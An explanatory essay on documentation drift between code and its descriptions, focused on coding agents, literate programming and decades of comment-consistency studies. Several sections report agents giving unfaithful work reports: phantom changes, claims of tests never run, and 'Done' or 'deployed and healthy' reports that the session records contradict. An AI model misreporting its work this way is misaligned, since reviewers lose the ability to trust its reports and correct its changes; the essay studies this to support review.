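# Documentation drift and the oversight of AI-built software

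## What documentation drift is and why reviewers depend on written explanations

Documentation drift is any mismatch between software and the text that describes it. It can grow slowly, as people change the code without updating the text, or be there from the start. Programmers have complained about it for decades, but it matters more now because coding agents produce both the software and the text. A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that edits files, runs commands and delivers software changes over many steps. It usually also writes the explanation of each change, and the people who decide whether to accept the change often start from that explanation.

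### From request to merge

Teams keep shared software in a repository, a collection of files and the full history of changes to them. A change begins with a request, which may be a formal bug report or one sentence typed to an agent. Whoever takes on the job works on a branch, a separate line of the history where unfinished edits don't affect the version others use. Each saved step on the branch is a commit. When the work looks ready, its author opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Reviewers discuss it, ask for changes, and merge or reject it.

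GitHub's *About pull requests* describes these stages on its platform, which hosts much of the world's open software. A reviewer sees the description and discussion on one tab, the commits on another, and the results of automated tests on a third. A fourth tab shows the diff, which lists the exact lines the change adds and removes.

The diff is the change itself, and most of the rest is text about it. Comments are notes in the source code that the computer ignores. A docstring sits with a function (a named piece of a program that other parts can call) in the code and describes its behaviour. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001) set the convention for the programming language Python that a docstring should cover what the function returns, its side effects and the errors it can raise. A commit message accompanies each commit, and a PR description accompanies the whole proposal. Both describe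 a single step from one version to the next, so later edits to the code cannot make them false as history. A docstring describes the present version, so somebody has to update it when the function's behaviour changes.

Agents have added two more kinds of text, work reports and instruction files. A work report is the agent's account, at the end of a task or stage, of what it did, checked and found. The fuller record is the transcript, which contains all the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs. An instruction file is a text file in the repository, written by people to tell agents about the project. AGENTS.md, a format used in more than 60,000 open-source projects, typically holds build steps, test commands and style rules, and an agent will try to run the test commands it finds there. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer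 who considers such a file the most important asset in working with agents and revises it constantly. An outdated line in the file can mislead an agent before it has written anything.

### One function, four kinds of disagreement

Suppose a shop's program keeps a table of credit limits, and this Python function looks up a customer:

```python
def credit_limit(limits, customer):
    """Return the customer's limit, or None if there is no entry."""
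    return limits[customer]
```

`None` is Python's value for "nothing". A programmer who trusts the docstring will write code that expects `None` for a new customer. But when a key is missing from the table, the square brackets make Python raise a `KeyError`, and the program stops unless other code catches the error. The docstring therefore contradicts the code.

If the docstring is shortened to "Return the customer's limit," it no longer says anything false, but leaving out the error is an omission. A gap counts as an omission if readers can fairly expect the missing information, and here they can, because the Python convention includes errors in what a docstring should document. PR descriptions can have omissions too. For example, a description might mention one small fix when the diff also rewrites the login page. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull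 Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one type of message-code inconsistency, a mismatch between a commit message or PR description and the diff it describes.

Another type that Gong and colleagues identify is the phantom change, where a description claims work that was never done. For example, an agent asked to return `None` for missing customers might open a PR whose description announces the new behaviour and a test for it, although the diff contains neither. This can happen innocently. According to *Explore Agentic Development*, Visual Studio Code's guide to using agents, an agent's first commit can contain no changes, with the real code following in later commits. A description written at that stage is really a plan, and it becomes false if the code never arrives. One of the quick checks Gong and colleagues recommend to reviewers is therefore to make sure the diff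 is not empty. Reviewers can't check the claim "I ran the tests" this way, because running a test leaves no trace in a diff.

The remaining kind is text that was true until the code changed. Perhaps the function's last line used to be `return limits.get(customer)`, which does give `None` for a missing key. A colleague then switched to square brackets so that missing customers would cause a visible failure, but left the docstring alone. In *The worth of comments*, a 2011 discussion on a Python mailing list, one participant invented almost the same case, in which a docstring names one error, the requirement changes, and somebody edits the code to raise a different error without updating the docstring. The colleague's edit is a missing co-change, a change to code with no matching change to its documentation. A missing co-change is only a warning sign, because many edits leave the documentation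 correct.

A stale docstring can be identical to one that was wrong from the start, so reviewers need the history to tell them apart. The difference affects the repair. If the docstring was once true and a colleague changed the behaviour on purpose, the text probably needs updating. If it was never true, the bug may well be in the code. Docstrings take time to go stale, but an agent can write a function and a docstring that contradicts it in the same minute, despite the hope behind literate programming that writing the two together keeps them in agreement.

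### What to check a text against

Python's official style guide states that "comments that contradict the code are worse than no comments." Ewing (2011) argued in a mailing-list discussion that either the comment or the code may be wrong, and that the right response is to find out which. Deleting the comment removes the redundancy that exposed the problem. An agent that rewrites the docstring to match faulty code does the same damage while making the file look tidier.

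Finney (2011) replied that Ewing had left out a common possibility, that both are wrong, and said he would bet on that one. The credit-limit function could be such a case. If the shop wanted new customers to have a limit of zero, then `None` and `KeyError` are both mistakes, and comparing the docstring with the code will not reveal that.

So there are three separate things to hold a text against: the code as it stands, the record of the work, and what the user wanted. A text can match one and fail another. Take the request that missing customers should return `None`, and three possible outcomes:

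| Text | Situation | Code as it stands | Record of the work | What the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring: "Return None if there is no entry" | The function raises an error | Fails | Does not apply | Matches |
| Docstring: "Raise KeyError if there is no entry" | The function raises that error | Matches | Does not apply | Fails |
| Work report: "Missing customers now return None. I tested this case." | The function returns None, but the agent never ran a test | Matches | Fails | Matches |

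The last row differs from the others because the function works, but the work report gives the reviewer a false reason to believe that it does. The reviewer may then skip a test they would otherwise have run. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and can describe successful work inaccurately. An unfaithful report here means a work report containing a claim that the agent's own records contradict or do not support. Overclaiming is the narrower case of reporting work, or a level of completion, that the transcript contradicts.

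An unfaithful explanation is a different problem, in which the model's stated reason does not reflect what produced its answer or action. The transcript may not expose this, because the model also wrote the reasoning in it. The commands and their outputs are more reliable evidence.

Yang and colleagues studied real sessions in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. In one, an agent asked to update a particular PR merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the shared server and reported "Done". The tests and the push were both in the record, but the agent had pushed to a branch in the main repository. The PR drew on a branch in a contributor's separate copy, so it was not updated. In another session, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but on an older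 version, and the old process was still running. A third agent told its user that a fix was "already on that PR" when the PR had merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

Each of these agents had real evidence from work it had done, but attached it to the wrong place or the wrong version. In the first case, a reviewer who asked only whether the tests passed would get a correct answer but still accept a false report.

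### Why delegation raises the stakes

People also write false comments, and did so long before agents, but a developer who delegates work to an agent has to check a finished change and an account of it without having seen either being written. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works on a task in the background for up to 59 minutes, creates the branch, writes the commit messages and pushes the commits. With an assistant inside the editor, GitHub notes, the developer still handles the branch, commits, push and PR description by hand.

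Since March 2026, each commit by GitHub's Copilot coding agent has included a link to its session log (*Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. Developers may still not read the log. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many took shortcuts, assuming that the agent had followed the agreed plan or that passing tests guaranteed correct code. One described eyeballing the agent's closing summary to see that it "did the right thing based on what it said".

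The effort of reading code explains most of this. Developers told the interviewers that code they had not written was slow to understand, and that they had to reread everything after each correction because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. A summary stays a paragraph long whether the diff is ten lines or two thousand. Not every participant relied on summaries, though. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave agents small tasks, which need less watching.

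The agent that wrote the code also wrote the description of it. Human authors often described their own PRs too, but a reviewer could ask them what they had meant. One respondent to a survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) complained that with AI-generated code there is "no author intent to appeal to". An agent that misreads the request can also repeat the mistake in the code, the tests and the description, so a reviewer who compares them finds no discrepancy.

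The same survey also gives the best reason to doubt that reviewers simply believe what agents write. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human and AI-authored PRs. For human PRs, respondents ranked working out the intent from the description first of eight review activities by time spent, with an average rank of 2.98. For AI-authored PRs it fell to fourth, at 4.01, behind reasoning about the logic, checking the tests and inspecting the surrounding code, while running the code themselves moved up. Only 8.8% said that an explanation, from either the PR description or the person who prompted the agent, was what most often satisfied them enough to approve. These results fit poorly with Gong and colleagues' premise that agents' PRs are largely black boxes, which forces reviewers to rely on the descriptions.

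Still, these are reviewers' descriptions of their own habits, and ranks show only how activities compare with each other. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises work by Duma and colleagues, who found that many such PRs receive no review at all. When people do get involved, they often steer the agent instead of inspecting its code. The two findings are compatible, because careful reviewers may well distrust the written explanation, but many changes never reach a careful reviewer. People therefore probably depend most on the explanation when a change gets little review.

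Even sceptical developers need some way to decide where to look, and agents' summaries are used for that too. A description that leaves out the login page gives them no reason to open that file. The text also continues to influence work after the merge. As Yang and colleagues point out, the next developer or agent to continue the work will read the report without retracing the steps behind it, so a false claim that survives review may never be checked again.

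## Theory: whether writing code and explanation together keeps them in agreement

One proposal for preventing drift is to write the program and its explanation as a single document. Knuth, in *Literate Programming* (1984), asked programmers to work like essayists, explaining to other people what they want the computer to do and embedding the code in the explanation. Bentley (1986), in *Programming Pearls*, described this as treating a program as a message to its readers.

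Knuth's system, WEB, runs two programs on one source file. TANGLE extracts the code, arranges it in the order the computer needs and discards the prose. WEAVE produces a typeset article that contains both the code and the prose. Since the program and the article come from the same file, Knuth wrote, "they are consistent with each other".

### What tangle and weave guarantee

Knuth's example prints the first thousand prime numbers. These lines come from its second section, as he typed them, with dots for the parts left out:

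```
@ ... we declare the value |m=1000| as a compile-time constant. ...

@<Program to print...@>=
program print_primes(output);
const @!m=1000;
...
```

The first line is prose. The line beginning `@<` names the piece of code that follows, so that other sections can refer to it. TANGLE turns the code into this:

```
{1:}{2:}PROGRAM PRINTPRIMES(OUTPUT);
CONST M=1000;{5:}RR=50; ...
```

TANGLE has removed the prose, and the numbers in braces show which section each piece of code came from. `RR=50` comes from section 5, where Knuth explains that each printed page will have 50 rows. He could put the explanation where a reader would want it, because TANGLE moves the code to wherever the Pascal language requires it.

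WEAVE prints the same lines that TANGLE extracts, so the code in the article is the real code, whereas snippets copied into a manual go out of date when somebody edits the program. But a printout matches the program only when it is fresh. Typesetting a long program took minutes, and Knuth admitted that programmers usually worked from paper copies that were "slightly obsolete".

The prose has no such protection. If someone who wants 2,000 primes changes the constant `m` to 2000, the sentence above it still gives the value as 1000. TANGLE discards that sentence and WEAVE only formats it, so both report no error and the article contradicts itself. The edit also breaks the program, because the variable `ord` would have to reach 33 and section 19 caps it at 30. Neither TANGLE nor WEAVE warns about the cap, but a programmer who reads section 19 will know to raise it, because Knuth wrote beside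 it that it was enough for m = 1000 and gave the condition it has to meet.

Bentley, Knuth and McIlroy (1986), in *A Literate Program*, published a larger example together with a review. Jon Bentley had set the problem of printing the *k* most common words in a text file. Knuth solved it in WEB, and Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs reviewed the result. McIlroy liked the method and thought that having to explain design choices must help a programmer to clarify them. But he warned that WEB "can't guarantee that the documentation agrees perfectly with the program". Read literally, the description of one function required a number at the very start of the text, whereas the code also accepted blanks before it. (An earlier section did mention the blanks, so the code agreed with one part of the prose and not with another.)

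McIlroy missed at least one other mismatch. Knuth's explanation of how the program stores words treats N as the fifteenth letter of the alphabet, while the program's own table of letters correctly has it as the fourteenth. According to Bentley, Knuth insisted on publishing the program with its errors because they showed that WEB does not eliminate mistakes.

McIlroy's larger objection was to the program itself. Knuth had built everything from scratch, including an ingenious data structure, for a job that McIlroy did by chaining six short Unix commands. "I buy the discipline. I do not buy the result," McIlroy wrote. Readers disagreed about how much such a small example could prove. Van Wyk reported in a follow-up column that one reader doubted WEB would suit a large project, while another suspected it looked clumsy here because Knuth had designed it for large ones. Knuth's explanation was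 clear and almost entirely accurate, but that did not settle whether he had built the right thing.

### Reviving the idea with language models

Literate programming never became common. Knuth suspected that it might suit only those computer scientists who like to write. Language models remove that obstacle because they can write the prose, and several groups have proposed new versions of literate programming.

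Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Renaissance of Literate Programming in the Era of LLMs*, describe a form of literate programming for large projects, in which a single document can hold the code for many files. They state that moving back and forth between document and program ensures that changes in the narrative reach the compiled code. This is true of the code blocks in the narrative, but if a developer edits an English sentence, the code that tangling produces stays the same. Their experiments test how well models generate code from such documents, not whether the prose stays accurate.

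A model can, however, carry an edit from the explanation to the code or from the code to the explanation. *Natural Language Outlines for Code* (Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype built at Google around outlines, which are short statements that each summarise the block of code beneath them. In one example, a developer changes the file format in the outline from "JSON" to "CSV", and the model rewrites the code that reads the file and corrects the docstring. When the developer changes a calculation in the code from total quantity to total value, the model updates the outline to match. This addresses staleness, which Knuth's tools relied on the author to prevent.

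The synchronisation is still a model's prediction, so Shi and colleagues call the code the "source of truth", ask developers to review the model's edits, and suggest marking generated comments with an asterisk so that people trust them cautiously. To test accuracy, they had six people supply 30 Python functions from real projects and rate generated outlines of them. With the best model and method, the raters judged 24 outlines completely correct, five mostly correct and one incorrect. Five of the six raters also co-wrote the paper. Today's models would probably do better, but the test used functions from existing projects, so it provides little evidence about outlines of code based on a misread request.

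Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, tries to make more of the prose checkable. In Burke's language, notlob, one file holds the explanation, the code and tests. A file on the Fibonacci sequence explains that each number is the sum of the two before it, and a test beside that sentence checks the same rule on many inputs. If somebody breaks the code, the test fails. But the computer runs only the test, so the protection depends on somebody having translated the sentence into a test. In a game written in notlob, the prose asserted formal properties that the game needed to work, but no one had written tests of this kind for them. Burke also asked two chat sessions to act as critics of notlob and its projects, and the problems they found included drift between prose and code. These are anecdotes, as Burke says, and there was no controlled evaluation.

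### The argument from independence

Even perfect agreement between text and code matters to a user mainly as evidence that the program does what they wanted, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the text came from.

If two people read a request separately, and one writes the code while the other writes the text, a mismatch shows that at least one of them made an error. Suppose each misreads 10 requests in every 100, and their misreadings are unrelated. The code will be wrong for 10 requests. For nine of those, the person writing the text will have understood the request, so the text and code will disagree and somebody can investigate. For the tenth, the text might agree with the wrong code. If one model instead reads each request once and writes both, the code is still wrong for 10 requests, but the text can agree with it every time.

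Most real cases fall between these two. If each author misreads a share *p* of requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misreadings, the share that both misread is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1, both misread 1 request in 100 when ρ is 0, 5.5 when ρ is 0.5, and 10 when ρ is 1. Two people's misreadings will probably be correlated, since a badly worded request will mislead both.

Take a shop owner who asks an agent to "make delivery free on orders over £50". The owner means the amount that the customer actually pays. The agent assumes the value of the basket before discounts, and writes:

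```python
def delivery_fee(basket, discount):
    """Charge nothing if the basket, before discounts, exceeds 50 pounds."""
    return 0 if basket > 50 else 4
```

A customer with a £60 basket and a £15 discount pays £45, so the owner would want to charge for delivery, but this function makes it free. The docstring describes the code exactly, and any test the agent writes from the same understanding will pass.

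A slip is different from a misreading. Suppose the agent intends the limit to be 50 but types 500 in the code. Whether a comparison of text and code exposes either error depends on who or what wrote the text, and from what:

| Source of the text | Slip: the code has 500 | Misreading: the code ignores discounts |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague who spoke to the owner | Mismatch | Mismatch, unless the colleague misread the request in the same way |
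| The agent, from its own reading of the request | Mismatch | Text and code agree |
| A model that sees only the code | Text and code agree | Text and code agree |
| A model that sees only the request | Mismatch | The text repeats "orders over £50", which seems to fit |

Text generated from the code will accurately report that delivery is free above £500. It contains nothing about intent, so it helps only a reader who already has an idea of what the function should do. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) relies on such a reader. It proposes documentation that a tool derives from the code in a mostly deterministic way, so that a person can compare it with what they meant and notice where their request was vague. Shi and colleagues' work on malware relies on the same kind of reader. They gave 30 specialists who vet Android apps outlines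 of functions extracted from real apps, and the specialists rated 83.8% of the outlines completely correct. An outline that only restates the code is useful to these specialists because they know what a legitimate app should not do.

Text generated from the request alone can describe a program that does not exist. Comparing it with the code is therefore a good way to catch mistakes, but it is dangerous for a reviewer to treat it as a description of the code.

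Burke saw an agent question a contradiction within the project's files but repeat problems that took outside knowledge to notice. The project was to date a poem traditionally attributed to Sappho, and it started from a human-written specification. The agent noticed almost at once that the example code contradicted itself about data types, and asked what to do. But it copied two misspelled names from the specification without comment, along with an under-examined assumption about the direction of a mountain from a town.

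### Testing the argument with planted bugs

Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, applies the argument to AI reviewers. A reviewer that sees only the code has nothing to compare it with, and if it belongs to the same family of models as the one that wrote the code, it is likely to share that model's blind spots. A model from another company has partly different blind spots, but it still has no statement of what the user wanted. Zietsman would therefore start with executable specifications, which are concrete examples that a computer can run against the program. For the shop, one might be that a customer with a £60 basket and a £15 discount pays for delivery. AI reviewers would then handle what these examples cannot capture, such as problems with the program's structure.

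Zietsman ran three experiments, each with five Python functions and one planted bug per function. Every reviewer examined every function five times without a specification. Separately, Zietsman ran prepared examples aimed at the bugs, which caught all 15.

The first experiment used textbook errors, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, and had only one reviewer, Anthropic's Claude. Claude found every bug in every run, which did not support the hypothesis. Zietsman concluded that the problem must come from rules that a reviewer cannot work out from the code.

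The second experiment used rules from specialised fields. Zietsman noticed that the docstrings in the first run stated the correct rules, so Claude could find the bugs by comparing the code with the text. A docstring that carries knowledge from outside the code is a specification, but an agent that did not know the rule could not have written it. After Zietsman replaced the docstrings with neutral ones, Claude found three bugs in all five runs, a fourth in four runs and a fifth in none. The bug it always missed was in a function that estimated interest rates by a method bond markets do not use. All five reviews raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

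The third experiment compared four reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, and Amazon Q, which ran on a version of an Anthropic model. The table shows how many times each reviewer found the bug in five runs.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Boundary of the "gas day" in the energy industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
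| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ships' identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A reviewer from another model family helped with the planted fuel reserve bug, which swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude asserted that the swapped times were the official rule, while Gemini caught the error. But no reviewer caught the misplaced diagnosis code, so using different model families was not enough to catch every bug.

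The table fits less well with the idea that models from one family share blind spots. Claude and Codex have identical scores even though they come from rival companies, while Claude and Amazon Q belong to the same family but differ on two of the five functions. Zietsman suggests that Amazon's extra training may have narrowed the model's knowledge.

Five functions are too few to settle any of this. Repeating a review shows how consistent a model is on one function, but doesn't add functions to the sample. If all the reviewers miss one bug in five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, and even that assumes a random sample. Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis and had examples that targeted them, an advantage an ordinary specification would not have. The results were also fragile, since Amazon Q's score fell from five to two when Zietsman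 deleted one unused line that hinted at the answer in the gas-day function.

The experiments also used planted bugs, so they show that reviewers overlook violations of rules they do not know. They do not show whether a model is worse at spotting its own misreadings than at spotting another model's, as the argument from independence implies.

### Human authors write both too

People also write code and comments together, and a programmer who misunderstands a request will probably document the misunderstanding. Knuth's word-counting program shows a similar problem, although he departed from the request deliberately. Bentley had asked for a program that takes a text file and a number, but Knuth's version expects the number at the top of the text file, to avoid Pascal's awkward handling of multiple input files. McIlroy complained that this violated the spirit of the request. He noticed the departure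 because he knew what Bentley had asked for. Comparing Knuth's explanation with his code would not have revealed it, because the two agree.

The weakness comes from having one author, whether a person or a model, write both the code and the explanation. Comparing the two can still reveal many errors, because an author who makes a slip in one may not repeat it in the other. Knuth's fifteenth letter was such a slip, and researchers have found real bugs in human-written software by finding comments that contradict the code.

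Writing code and explanation together may also improve the code. Knuth found that he spent less time debugging when he explained a program as he wrote it, and Zhang and colleagues report that literate documents can help models generate better code. Writing an explanation could therefore make an agent's program more likely to be correct, even if the explanation is poor evidence that the program is correct.

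The bigger change with agents is that fewer separate interpretations of a request remain. On a human team, the programmer, tester and reviewer may each interpret the request themselves, although a lone programmer has no such help. One agent can write the code, docstring, tests and PR description, and a team may then ask another copy of the same model to review them. People's mistakes also seem to vary more than models' do. Zietsman cites a 2025 study of automatically generated tests in which models' errors clustered tightly while human errors were widely spread. If misread requests follow the same pattern, a second copy of the model will catch far fewer of them than a second person would.

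## Human-written software: what decades of comment studies found

Before coding agents, researchers studied documentation drift in text that people had written, mostly comments in open-source projects. Much of this work is now dated, but it supplies many of the methods researchers still use and the closest thing to a baseline for agents.

### Turning a comment into a check

In *iComment*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) described what they believed was the first tool to check ordinary English comments against code. Software of the time could not interpret arbitrary comments, so the tool looked only for rules about two topics, function calls and locks. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once by making one wait until the other has finished. If a function doesn't take the lock when it should, the program may run for months before two parts change the data at the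 same time and corrupt it.

One of the rules came from a hardware driver in Linux:

```c
/* Caller must hold instance lock! */
static int reset_hardware( ... ) { ... }
```

iComment first collected comments that contained "lock" along with a word that often accompanies it, such as "hold" or "acquire". It then worked out the grammar of each sentence, so that here it could identify "hold" as the verb and the instance lock as its object. Next, a decision tree, which sorts items by asking a series of simple questions, matched the sentence to one of 12 rule templates. It asked, for example, whether the comment stood outside a function and whether it contained a word like "must". Tan and colleagues had trained the trees on 543 comments that they labelled by hand.

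The matching template was that a program must take a certain lock before entering a certain function. iComment took the name of the lock from the sentence and the name of the function from the code just below it. It then followed possible paths through the program, tracking whether the program held the lock. On one path, the function `in2000_bus_reset` called `reset_hardware` without holding the lock. The Linux developers confirmed that the code was wrong and fixed it.

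The same method found an incorrect comment in Mozilla, the browser project. According to the comment, callers of the function `ConvertToSID` had to hold a lock, but the code released the lock before making the call. This time the code was right, and a developer replied that they should have removed the comment.

iComment guessed which side was at fault by counting. If more than about 80% of the relevant code obeyed a rule, it treated the exceptions as bugs. If more than 75% broke the rule, it reported a bad comment, and for anything in between it reported nothing. So if nine calls out of ten took the lock, the tenth was a suspected bug, but if only one did, the comment was the suspect.

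Because iComment relies on counting, it would mark a correct comment as wrong if every caller omitted the lock. But it would still report the mismatch, whereas a tool that only compared pieces of code with each other would find no inconsistency. Tan and colleagues judged that at least 37 of the mismatches they found would have been very hard to detect from the code alone.

iComment extracted 1,832 rules from Linux, Mozilla and two other large programs, and reported 98 mismatches. Tan and colleagues judged 60 of them real and 38 false alarms. Of the 60, 33 were bugs and 27 were bad comments, and developers had confirmed 19 by publication. That is about one real mismatch for every 30 rules, but it isn't an error rate for comments in general, because the tool covered two topics and could miss violations, and 51 of the 60 mismatches came from Linux.

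### How often people updated comments

Fluri, Würsch and Gall (2007), in *Do code and comments co-evolve?*, studied whether developers changed comments when they changed code. They linked comments to nearby code in three open-source programs and followed both through successive versions. They found that 97% of comment changes came in the same revision (saved version) as the associated code change.

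The 97% figure leaves out comments that nobody updated. Suppose 1,000 code changes each make a comment false, and developers correct only 100 of those comments, 97 immediately and three later. The figure would still be 97%, even though 900 false comments would remain in the program.

*Analyzing the co-evolution of comments and source code* (Fluri, Würsch and colleagues, 2009), a follow-up study of eight systems, found a similar pattern. In six of the systems, code and comments changed together in 90% of cases. The exception was changes to APIs, the parts of a program that other programs call. Developers tended to re-document those in a later revision, which surprised the researchers. This delay is unfortunate because people who call an API often rely on its documentation instead of reading the code.

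*Suboptimal Comments in Java Projects* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 24 million comment changes in 4,392 repositories. About 15.5% were made without a change to the corresponding code. The share was 36% for updates to existing Javadoc comments, Java's version of docstrings. These results are compatible with the 97% because Fluri and colleagues counted only comment changes prompted by a code change, while Wang and colleagues counted all comment changes, including corrected typos.

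Most of the separate changes also did not correct false statements. Wang and colleagues classified a sample with roughly equal numbers of added, deleted and updated comments. Of the 3,763 labels they assigned, 1,377 were for adding a comment and 1,190 for deleting an old one, and only 243 were for fixing an inconsistency with the code. Where commit messages gave a reason for the change, it was sometimes procrastination, such as a finished to-do item that nobody had removed.

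Measuring how often developers leave comments alone requires starting from the code changes. Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, using the full histories of 1,500 popular Java projects, about 3.3 million commits. A program broke each commit into small edits, such as a new variable or a changed condition, and checked whether the comments on the same function or class (a bundle of related functions and data) changed too. Function comments changed in 7% of cases and class comments in 13%. Wen and colleagues did not know how far the two groups overlapped, so they concluded that between 13% and 20% of code changes triggered a comment change.

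This result can't really confirm the earlier work, though they present it as doing so, because it is a share of code changes. The earlier work measured the share of comment changes that code changes had prompted, which was between 23% and 52%, depending on the program.

The remaining 80% or more are code changes without a matching comment change, which does not necessarily mean that a comment became stale. In one example from the study, a developer on the Alluxio project renamed a variable from `mIn` to `mStream`, which altered several functions. Only one of them had a comment that mentioned the old name, and that comment was wrong for 20 days. The other functions needed no comment update.

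Some of the neglected comments could cause bugs. In the bitcoinj project, a developer fixed a bug by correcting the name of a timeout setting but left the wrong name in an example inside a comment. Anyone who copied the example would have brought the bug back.

### How many comments were wrong

An updated comment is not reliable evidence that the old one was wrong, either. Researchers who train automatic checkers have often assumed that when a developer updates a comment along with the code, the old comment contradicted the new code. Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, tested this on a widely used dataset drawn from 1,518 Java projects. They read 600 cases labelled "inconsistent" and found a real inconsistency in only 326. In most of the others, the developer had just added or removed information.

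The dataset's creators had checked a sample and estimated that 26–28% of the labels were wrong, not 46%. The estimates may differ because of how strictly each team treated omissions. The creators also found errors in the other direction, with 8–12% of the "consistent" labels wrong.

Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026), in *DocPrism*, avoided the problem by examining functions and their documentation as they stood, without using their history. Their sample was 1,991 functions from 20 open-source projects in four programming languages. A language model flagged about 17% of the functions, and a person then checked each flag. At least 11% of the functions had documentation that contradicted the code or promised something the code didn't do. In one, the documentation described a result as the highest position in a list plus one, but the code didn't add the one.

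The 11% is a minimum, because nobody looked for errors in the functions that the model did not flag. Xu and colleagues also excluded documentation that was merely incomplete, which is sensible because documentation is meant to be shorter than code. However, one person made most of the judgements alone. The researchers describe the functions as written by developers, but projects this recent may contain some text that a model helped to write.

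This is the most useful baseline of these figures because it measures whether the text is wrong, not whether somebody changed it. It suggests that at least one function in ten in ordinary open-source code has some false documentation. It doesn't measure how many of the errors matter.

### Do wrong comments cause bugs?

Tan and colleagues found cases in which incorrect comments clearly misled programmers. A comment in Mozilla gave the wrong command for freeing a piece of memory, and code elsewhere in the project then used that command. Eight other comments implied that certain network functions always wait for an operation to finish, when this depends on a setting. According to a Mozilla bug report, many developers believed the comments, and some "very wrong code" resulted.

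These cases show that a false comment can mislead a competent programmer. But Tan and colleagues found them by searching bug reports by hand, so the cases can't show how often this happens.

Statistical studies cover more code but are worse at identifying causes. Ibrahim and colleagues (2012) studied three large open-source systems and, according to Wen and colleagues, found that bugs were more likely after unusual commenting behaviour, such as leaving a comment unchanged in a part of the program where developers normally updated comments. Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, objected that this earlier work looked only at whether code and comments changed together, not at what the comments meant.

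Radmanesh and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to judge the meaning. They traced bug fixes in Apache Software Foundation projects back to the commits that had introduced the bugs, and drew an equal number of commits that had not introduced bugs for comparison. For each commit in both groups, they had the model identify which changes from the previous seven days had left a comment outdated.

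Changes with outdated comments had around 1.5 times the odds of being followed by a bug-introducing commit. That odds ratio sounds like a larger difference than it is. If 20 in every 100 ordinary commits followed such a change, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean that about 27 in every 100 bug-introducing commits did. The association was weaker over a longer, 14-day window.

This has at least three possible explanations. The outdated comment may have misled the next programmer, as in Mozilla. The developer may have been in a hurry, and people who skip updating the comment probably skip some of the testing too. Or the code may have changed often, giving more chances both for the comment to become outdated and for a bug to appear. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because a misled programmer might well make the mistake within days, but a rushed week would produce the same pattern.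 An experiment that gives programmers identical code with either a true or a false comment would be a better test.

I would expect hurry to explain a good part of the association, though the data can't confirm it.

Which of these explanations is right matters for code written by agents. If false comments mislead people, an agent's false comments should mislead them too. But if neglected comments are mainly a symptom of haste, reviewers may soon lose a warning sign, because an agent can easily rewrite every docstring even when the change is careless.

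### Comparing people with agents

Most of these studies measure whether somebody updated a comment after the code changed. They therefore provide little evidence about text that was already false when it was written, which is a central worry with agents.

People sometimes write comments that are wrong from the start. Wen and colleagues read 500 commits whose messages suggested a comment update and found one such comment, which the programmer had copied from a different calculation. In 35 commits, developers corrected a wrong description of what the code did, but the researchers could not trace whether the description had started out wrong or become wrong later. The 11% from Xu and colleagues also mixes new errors with old ones. Comparing it with the error rate in docstrings that an agent has just written would be unfair to people, because some of the human text may have had years to become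 outdated.

The human studies also concentrate on comments. They don't provide a baseline for PR descriptions or work reports.

To compare people and agents directly, researchers would have both make the same changes, then check every statement each wrote about those changes. Ge, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made part of this comparison in *LLMCup*. They gave language models the old code, the new code and the old comment, and used a second model to choose the best of several updated comments. Human raters judged the results on consistency, naturalness and helpfulness, and on average preferred them to the developers' own updates.

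In one example, a function that used to return a list of names now returned only true or false. The developer's new comment left out the return value, while the model's correctly explained that the function returns true if it succeeds. So models can update comments better than people, at least when they are given the finished code change. But the ratings don't measure how often the comments were wrong. The models were also describing somebody else's work, so they had no unfinished tasks or tests of their own to report.

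## Public repositories: how often agents' descriptions and documents fail to match their code

Agents submit much of their work in public, so researchers can compare what an agent wrote about a change with the change itself. Most studies so far use one dataset, AIDev, which *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced. It contains pull requests (PRs) on GitHub by five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Researchers usually work with a curated subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 projects with more than 100 GitHub stars each.

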